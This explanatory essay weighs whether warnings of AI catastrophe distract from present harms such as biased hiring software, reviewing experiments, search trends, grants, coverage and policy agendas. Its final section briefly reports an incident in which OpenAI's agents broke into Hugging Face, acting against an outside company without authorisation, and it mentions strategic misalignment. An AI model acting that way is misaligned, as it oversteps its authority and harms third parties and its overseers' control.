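Whataboutism means answering a criticism by pointing to some other wrong. A government accused of jailing journalists might reply that its accuser tortures prisoners. In survey experiments published in 2024, the political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin found that Americans became less supportive of their own government's position when a foreign government answered its criticism by bringing up American misdeeds. The effect was stronger when the misdeeds were recent and similar to those being criticized, but it depended little on which country replied.

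These experiments show that whataboutism can persuade an audience, which gives people a reason to use it. They do not show that everyone who mentions a second problem is avoiding the first. Whittaker and Buolamwini had worked on those harms for years when they made the distraction claim, and they were objecting to a change of subject, not answering an accusation.

An AI executive may call a concern a distraction to avoid questions about it. Suppose a legislator asks the head of an AI company about biased hiring software, and he replies that the real issue is extinction. If another legislator then asks him about extinction and he replies that people need help with fraud today, he is probably avoiding both questions. Either answer alone could be a sincere view about priorities.

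### Suspecting the speaker

Each AI camp also has theories about the other's motives. According to Bristow and colleagues, some critics of work on extinction call it elitist, arguing that well-off people worry about a danger to everyone because they are unlikely to suffer from AI in any other way. Others trace the concern to a flawed ideology with roots in eugenics, or to political advisers' conflicts of interest. Some people who worry about extinction, in turn, have dismissed complaints about present harms as "pet issues" of one political side or as arguments about status. They also complain that critics call their work a fetish or a religion instead of answering its arguments.

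The most common suspicion among critics is that AI companies warn of distant dangers to escape rules on present ones. A warning is evidence of this motive only if companies that want to escape the rules are more likely to warn than companies that don't.

In a made-up example, 30 out of 100 AI companies want to escape rules on present harms, and 18 of them warn of extinction for that reason. Of the other 70, 21 warn because they are worried. In all, 39 companies warn, and 18 of them, or 46%, have the hidden motive. Hearing a company's warning should therefore raise a listener's suspicion that it has this motive from 30% to 46%, but the listener should still think the company is slightly more likely to be sincere.

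A second listener thinks that hardly any informed person could really fear extinction, so she expects only one of the 70 other companies to warn out of worry. By her estimate, 18 of the 19 companies that warn, or 95%, have the hidden motive. She is therefore almost certain that the warning is dishonest, although it is the same one the first listener heard.

Bristow and colleagues note that the disagreement over whether AI could escape human control also affects how far people assume good faith. Someone who finds the danger absurd will look for another explanation when an expert mentions it, and someone who finds it obvious may struggle to believe that a sceptic is sincere. This may be why arguments about motives so rarely persuade the other camp.

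The fact that a company benefits from its warnings doesn't prove that it gives them for that reason. An umbrella shop benefits from a forecast of rain, but the forecast may still be honest. How the company responds to proposed laws is better evidence of its motives.

| Proposed law | If the company warns in order to escape present rules | If the company warns because it is worried |
|---|---|---|
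| Costly safety tests for its own most powerful models | Praises the aim but lobbies against the details | Usually accepts the cost |
| Rules on biased hiring software | Opposes them and says that extinction should come first | May support or oppose them, but for other reasons |

Opposing rules on hiring software would not be enough to show that a company warns about extinction to distract from present harms, because most companies dislike rules that cost them money. It would be more telling if the company used extinction as an argument against those rules and then resisted rules on extinction too. Internal messages that discuss the tactic would be even stronger evidence, as would warnings that become more frequent or forceful whenever a bill on present harms comes up for a vote, or that began only when such bills were first introduced.

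Readers can also check whether people without the company's interests give the same warning. Hinton and Coxon, for example, had left their companies, so a wish to protect an employer explains their warnings less well, though former employees can still own shares or want an audience. Proof that a company acted out of self-interest would not discredit independent scientists who agree with it, or show that its warnings had weakened any regulation.

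People who warn of catastrophe and call present harms trivial deserve the same scrutiny. A nonprofit that raises money to prevent extinction gains if donors consider biased software a minor problem, and a researcher who has worked on extinction for ten years has a reputation to protect. One could check whether this affects what they say by looking at how they respond to rules on bias that would take nothing from their own work. If they welcome such rules but object to funding them from the budget for preventing extinction, they are probably worried about resources. If they ridicule even these rules, they may just think the harms are small, or they may dislike the people who campaign against those harms.

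Companies can also gain by calling concern about catastrophe a distraction. When Clegg made the distraction claim in 2023, Meta was releasing AI models for anyone to download. Laws against catastrophic risks might have restricted these releases, so Meta stood to gain if legislators thought the risks were remote. Again, this incentive is a reason to check the company's motive but doesn't prove what it was. A company that says a present problem is being neglected should be willing to accept rules on that problem, and its lobbying records would show whether it was.

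Whittaker made much the same claim as Clegg. Neither a wish to protect Meta nor hostility to large companies can explain why both of them made it. They could have had different motives, but they could also both have thought it was true.

### Disagreement about the size of the risks

A simpler explanation for much of this quarrel, which requires no hidden motives, is that people disagree about how large the risks are. Suppose two people both want to save as many lives as possible. One thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. Multiplying the two numbers gives an average of 800 million deaths, which makes almost any other problem look small. The other thinks the chance is one in a billion, which gives an average of eight deaths, so she will consider a conference on extinction a waste of time.

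Even people who agree about the facts of a problem can disagree about its priority. Lauderdale and Blumenau's *Polarization over the priority of political problems* distinguishes three possible reasons. Voters might disagree about how bad the problem is for each person affected, how common it is, or whether government action can solve it. With AI, two people might agree that a biased rejection is a serious injustice but disagree about how often it happens. Two others might agree that extinction is possible but disagree about whether any law could prevent it.

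Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break down what guests said about AI risks into conclusions and the premises behind them. They then paired optimists with pessimists and identified the premises on which each pair disagreed. In 82% of the pairs on extinction, the conclusions contradicted each other.

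If disagreements were spread evenly, each kind of premise would cause a share of them about equal to its share of the arguments. The table shows the main results for extinction, counting only root disagreements, which are those that did not follow from another disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
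| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts alone. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as real human connection, but there were too few of these arguments to be sure.

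This fits the view that people disagree mainly about the risks themselves, but it doesn't test that view directly, because Koçak and colleagues paired people who disagreed about the same risk rather than people who cared about different risks. They also state that they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. Two reviewers checked 200 of the arguments the models extracted and had no reservations about 196, but podcast guests may not mention reasons that would make them look bad.

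Motives can also affect forecasts. In Campbell and Kay's experiment, Republicans disputed a prediction about temperature more when they disliked the remedy. Wishful thinking can easily influence forecasts about AI because nobody can check them yet. So the finding that people disagree about the future doesn't show whether some of them have reasons to prefer one future to another.

Differences in values may matter more between the two AI camps than they did on the podcast. Bristow and colleagues argue that the camps have different priorities, regardless of how likely each thinks a catastrophe is. One mainly wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the other gives priority to the people who already bear most of the burdens. A person with the second view could think extinction fairly likely and still want more work on biased software.

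This honest disagreement does not fully explain why people call concern about extinction a distraction. To call it that, people who think time spent on extinction is wasted must also believe that the time would otherwise have gone to present harms. They may have seen time move from one to the other, or they may assume that attention is zero-sum.

Motivated reasoning could lead a critic to make that assumption, but experiments on groups cannot show that it did so for a particular critic. More than two fifths of the conservatives in Davidai and Ongis's research did not think in the way that suited their politics, and nobody could have identified them from their politics alone. A critic with a motive may also be right. A campaigner who resents the attention given to extinction risk may be the first to notice that a foundation has ended its grants for work on hiring software. Whatever her motive,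 the foundation's accounts will show whether the money went to work on extinction risk instead.

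## Whether warnings of AI catastrophe displace concern about present harms

People's motives for making the distraction claim do not show whether it is true. Political scientists tested part of the claim in experiments with 10,800 people and found that reading about AI catastrophe did not reliably make participants less concerned about present AI harms. The effects of such warnings on newspapers, foundations and legislatures are harder to measure, and the evidence about them is weaker.

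### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles, interviews and blog posts. In their version, talk of catastrophic AI risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, where they argue for regulating themselves.
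- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

The next step in the argument is that talk of catastrophe, if it has these effects, distracts from the harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues doubt every step. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Disproving one or two of the four effects would not refute the distraction claim, because any one of them might cause distraction on its own.

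Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT explains both this growth and the fear of AI catastrophe. But warnings of catastrophe came before ChatGPT and may have contributed to the boom. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the danger of extinction widely known, was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Still, a boom doesn't necessarily reduce concern about present harms, because more AI products could lead to more biased decisions and more people angry about them.

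Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics and politicians, not only executives, signed the May 2023 statement. They add that tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their industries by playing risks down, so AI executives probably owe their influence to wealth and position. That seems right, but warnings can still affect who else gets a hearing. Transformer describes how work on catastrophic risk happened for years "behind closed doors", among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. Campaigners against biased software had little chance of joining those conversations.

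Companies respond to present harms when these embarrass them. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that it had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted everyone to talk about danger. Swoboda and colleagues concede, though, that companies could cause "some distraction" if they spoke abstractly about future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

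Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, explain why a company might want to warn of AI catastrophe. They work for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the present effects of AI. They argue that if superintelligent AI stays under control, the company keeps its profits, and if it doesn't, profits will no longer matter. Either way, talking about the risk costs the company nothing in the near term. The argument is a good one when companies only talk about the risk, but it no longer applies once legislators propose costly safety tests.

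The evidence on legislators is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) gives the best counterexamples. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament. A year later, the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophe, to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The paper also cites critics who say that bills like SB 1047 steer debate towards speculative threats. SB 1047 took up legislators' time even though it was vetoed, but they also passed bills on deepfakes.

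Bareis and colleagues are less convincing about American policy. They write that Vice President JD Vance's ties to investors such as Marc Andreessen helped make extinction central to it. But Transformer reports that Andreessen has dismissed efforts to tell the public about AI risks as "propaganda".

Swoboda and colleagues object to inferring distraction from the four effects. They argue that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and that rules on current harms may also make extinction less likely. They accept that some choices conflict. For example, a team worried about present harms might spend its budget on removing biased and toxic material from training data, which some accounts of extinction risk imply would be ineffective against that risk.

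Loi and colleagues agree that work on AI catastrophe and work on present harms could in theory help each other. But they think this doesn't happen among people who multiply the chance of extinction by the number of lives at stake, including future generations, because even a tiny chance then outweighs any present harm. This is a good reason to expect displacement at a foundation that used to fund work on bias and then adopted this reasoning, but not among newspaper readers, who seldom make such calculations.

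### Three experiments with headlines

The best direct evidence about the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments, with different participants in each. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

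Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, another's covered its present harms, and the third's covered its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

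In the first study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later realised this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study included all three questions.

The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed people's answers. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi also adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four would probably be significant by chance.

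| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
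| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, so people evidently read them. Six of the seven results for present harms are increases, though only one increase remains significant after adjustment. If concern about catastrophe had reduced concern about bias and job loss, most of the results should have been decreases.

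The exception is the fall of 0.42 in how much impact people thought present harms would have. It just misses statistical significance after adjustment, and a defender of the distraction claim could reasonably cite it as evidence. But the third study, which was larger, found a slight rise. Its published figures imply that it ruled out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, at least for the people and questions it used.

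The gap between the two results is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the studies differed in other ways. In the second study, half of the participants were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome. In the third, the participants were American and rated every statement. The fall could also be an effect of comparison, since experiments on joint evaluation would suggest that losing a job looks smaller to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, even if that person is just as worried about losing one.

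In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about the same, which is surprising because a catastrophe could threaten the human species. Some may have found a catastrophe too far-fetched to imagine its effects.

The article's title makes a stronger claim than Hoes, one of its authors, made in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Hoes said only that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. That wording fits the results well because it leaves open that such talk sometimes does.

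### What the experiments could not measure

Hoes and Gilardi asked every participant about present harms. Even if the headlines had stopped someone from thinking about biased software, the question would have reminded them of it. The experiments therefore measured what people think of present harms when asked. They did not test the complaint, made by critics such as Whittaker, that fewer people are asking about those harms.

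The control group read nothing, so its answers are a good baseline for measuring the effect of adding an article about catastrophe. But a newspaper may print such an article in place of one about bias. Estimating the effect of that substitution requires comparing the group that read about catastrophe with the group that read about present harms. The paper plots both groups' ratings but reports no test of the difference.

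It also reports no test of whether reading about present harms makes people take catastrophe less seriously, so Yudkowsky's complaint that smaller issues derailed work on extinction remains untested. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could run this test.

The study's 19 outcomes include the importance of other societal issues and whether people signed a petition, but the main text gives results for neither. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether fear of AI distracts from climate change, as some people say, or whether the headlines affected what people did.

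Participants also saw only five headlines and answered questions immediately afterwards, and by 2024 they had already lived through a year of warnings. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced by gender and political views but did not represent the whole population. The experiments make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines noticeably reduce people's concern about bias or job loss, but they provide little evidence about the effect of months of coverage.

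### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

In 2023, before anyone had run such an experiment, Erich Grunewald looked for real-world signs that warnings of AI catastrophe were displacing concern about present harms. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the camp that worries about catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues base part of their case on his findings.

He first analyzed Google searches since January 2022 with a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI. The table gives results for six of his 14 topics, in standard deviations. An increase of 0.3 would move a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile.

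| Searches for | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | 95% interval | Overall change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |

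For the other eight topics, Grunewald could not distinguish the effect from zero. He concluded that interest in extinction had not reduced interest in current harms, with the possible exception of copyright. His figures are a little less favourable, because the interval for "AI ethics" also lies entirely below zero. The two clear increases are for a critic and an organisation, so warnings of extinction may have made people curious about those who disputed them without raising interest in the problems they work on.

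Searches for copyright rose a great deal after the warnings, yet Grunewald estimates from his model that interest in extinction held them back. Both could be true if lawsuits over training data would otherwise have attracted even more interest. The negative estimate could also arise because copyright happened to be in the news in weeks when extinction was not. Grunewald accepts that his model leaves out other influences and calls the results weak evidence.

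Critics of extinction warnings also gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before, and Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan gained many around that time. This could be because the warnings drew attention to present harms, or because the critics became better known for attacking the warnings.

Grunewald then looked at grants from two large American foundations to groups that work on present harms. In three cases, a foundation gave to the same group in both 2021 and 2023. Each amount below is the grant divided by the number of years it covered.

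| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying when they would spend it. These figures count against the idea that funding for such work stopped as soon as people began to talk about extinction. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. Grunewald's list includes no successor to two other grants from 2021.

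To cover a longer period, Grunewald considers the environmental movement, where the same source causes both a present harm, air pollution, and a predicted catastrophe, climate change. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths. Its share of deaths fell worldwide over three decades of growing concern about climate change, though not in poorer countries. Grunewald points out that this could have happened even if concern about climate change had been a distraction, since nobody knows how fast air pollution would have fallen without that concern.

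He ended by doubting that the question deserved so much effort. He argued that people would stop fighting about distraction if they agreed on how large the risks were. That may be true of the two sides in the dispute, but a legislator who takes both risks seriously still needs to know whether a hearing on one will displace a hearing on the other.

### Coverage and agendas since then

News coverage gives little support to the idea that doomsday stories crowded out coverage of other harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and classify the negative effects each article mentioned, and such effects appeared in 16,312 articles. Societal risks, such as misinformation and job loss, were the most common. Existential risks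 made up only a small part, although the period includes June 2023, when *Nature*'s editors wrote that doomsday talk was dominating debates about AI.

Two researchers checked how the model had categorized 1,060 of these effects and found about 15% in a plainly wrong category. A follow-up, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), reports that the attention given to nearly every kind of risk differed by country, so warnings may have taken up more of the news in some countries than in others.

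Public talk of catastrophe later subsided. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) described people moving on from fears of extinction to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. If fear of extinction had been suppressing concern about bias, that concern should have grown as the fear faded. The article describes no such growth. It gives an impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that when people stop thinking about one AI risk, they may not turn to another.

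The distraction claim is harder to reject when applied to official agendas. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms in them into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. They argue that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the dangers governments choose to discuss. Their main examples are the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023.

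By Grunewald's count, three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down misinformation or bias, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. That division of labour is defensible as long as those bodies and governments do address these problems.

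Whether the warnings displaced concern about present harms at the summit depends on whether Britain would have held it without them. If so, campaigners on discrimination may have lost two or three roundtables. If fear of catastrophe was the reason for the summit, they gained a roundtable they would not otherwise have had. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues do not examine this. Their review shows plentiful research on present harms, which makes its absence from an agenda more striking but doesn't explain it.

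Loi and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risk, placed a staff member with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022 through a fellowship programme. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The foundation also directed $336 million to research on keeping AI systems aligned with human aims. This is evidence that the foundation had access and money, but not that Heinrich neglected present harms or that the foundation would otherwise have spent the money on them. In the same period, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

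More recent policy doesn't look like a victory for the people who fear extinction. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts how President Trump issued an order in December 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, after Congress had refused to pass such a ban. By March 2026, with elections approaching, he had accepted some regulation, including measures on child safety and electricity prices near data centres. Voters' worries about present harms evidently still had influence. A ban on state regulation would have blocked laws on both hiring software and catastrophic risk, so campaigners for either had more to fear from the ban than from each other.

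In Britain, three people at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded over a hundred MPs and peers to publicly back AI safety measures by warning that AI could cause human extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports this and cites Hoes and Gilardi to reassure campaigners that talk of extinction does not reduce concern about other harms. Their experiments support that claim for members of the public who read a few headlines. No one has tested it on legislators, who must divide a limited number of sitting days among issues.

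Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, weigh both sides and leave open whether warnings of AI catastrophe divert agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention from present harms. That is still a fair judgement about institutions, because nobody has published a study comparing, for example, committees that heard warnings of extinction with similar committees that did not.

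### Allies or rivals

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, once made the distraction argument but has withdrawn it. In May 2023 he co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out in April 2025, he praised it and wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so their experiments were not the reason.

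Narayanan separated two versions of the argument. The first is about individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, and the second is about the coalitions of campaigners who influence policy, where one coalition might draw officials' attention away from the other. He thought events had not supported the second version either. Since Biden's order, he wrote, the two camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

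His change of mind carries some weight because he gained nothing obvious from it and had argued the other side in public. But a few cases in which both camps benefited cannot show how often one of them lost, especially since a failed attempt to get a minister's attention leaves less of a record than a signed order.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who considers extinction from AI a serious danger, thinks that concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms mostly help each other. People who learn of a new reason to fear AI, he thinks, rarely become less afraid of the old ones. He allows for exceptions when a budget is fixed, or when a quick remedy for a present problem would stop working on more powerful systems. He also thinks that campaigns about bias have hurt concern about extinction in Washington, because hostility to them has made officials suspicious of the word "safety". If so,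 concern about extinction suffered because it was grouped with another cause, not because the two competed for limited attention.

In the experiments, the increase in concern about present harms among people who saw warnings of catastrophe held up after adjustment only in the first study. He overstated the results when he read them as showing that such warnings clearly increase that concern.

Some campaigners against extinction from AI worry that allies with other concerns will draw attention away from theirs, much as their critics worried that warnings of extinction would draw attention away from present harms. Transformer reports that the commentator Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement built on jobs, data centres and child safety would end up dropping extinction from its demands. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replies that people worried about their jobs can still "believe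 in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and that a small group of experts will get nothing without those people's votes. The coalition they are arguing about barely exists, so neither side has much evidence. In February 2026, however, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders, whose politics centre on the power of billionaires.

There are other signs that the camps overlap more than their quarrels suggest. *From Paperclips to Bombs* analyses posts on LessWrong, a forum where many people who fear AI catastrophe write. After the release of ChatGPT, discussion there moved towards more tangible risks, but most authors wrote about the full range, including the forum's original concern. Tangible risks can include AI helping people make weapons, though, so the change may have brought little extra attention to biased software.

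In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and his co-authors look for policies that both sides can accept in a different dispute, over whether AI will become extremely powerful within a few years or spread gradually, as the internet did. Both sides support independent audits, more openness from developers, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself. An auditor who can inspect a company's models for dangerous abilities might also be able to inspect them for discrimination. But a law has to specify what auditors must look for, and campaigners could become rivals again over what to include.

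### When future risks become present ones

The claim that warnings of catastrophe are a distraction depends on separating present harms from hypothetical dangers. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes this separation, arguing that job loss, bias and concentrated power demand action now, while "none of the prerequisite phenomena" for an explosion of machine intelligence have appeared. It lists strategic misalignment, in which an AI system deliberately works against its makers' aims, among the phenomena nobody has seen.

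When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company, so the incident belongs with present harms such as fraud. It also resembles what people who fear catastrophe had predicted, because AI systems acted against an outside organisation in a way nobody had authorised. Legislators who hold a hearing on it address both subjects at once. The incident does not prove that AI will cause human extinction, but the concerns of people who fear catastrophe can no longer all be called speculative.

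Present harms from AI may also lead to catastrophe, according to experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and a 12.8% chance that false and misleading information, a standard example of a present harm, would do so. On these estimates, campaigning against misinformation is also a way of trying to prevent catastrophe, though not necessarily extinction.

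Displacement is harder to measure when the same event can be counted as either a present harm or a catastrophic risk. Suppose a newspaper prints ten stories about AI in a month: four on bias, three on extinction and three on the break-in at Hugging Face. A researcher who counts the break-in as a catastrophic risk will report that present harms received 40% of the coverage, while one who counts it as a present harm will report 70%. If the paper printed six stories on bias and four on extinction a year earlier, the first researcher will find that the share for present harms fell, and the second that it rose.

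The number of stories about bias has fallen from six to four by either count. A campaigner against biased hiring software has reason to object, but the stories that replaced those about bias covered a crime that had already happened.
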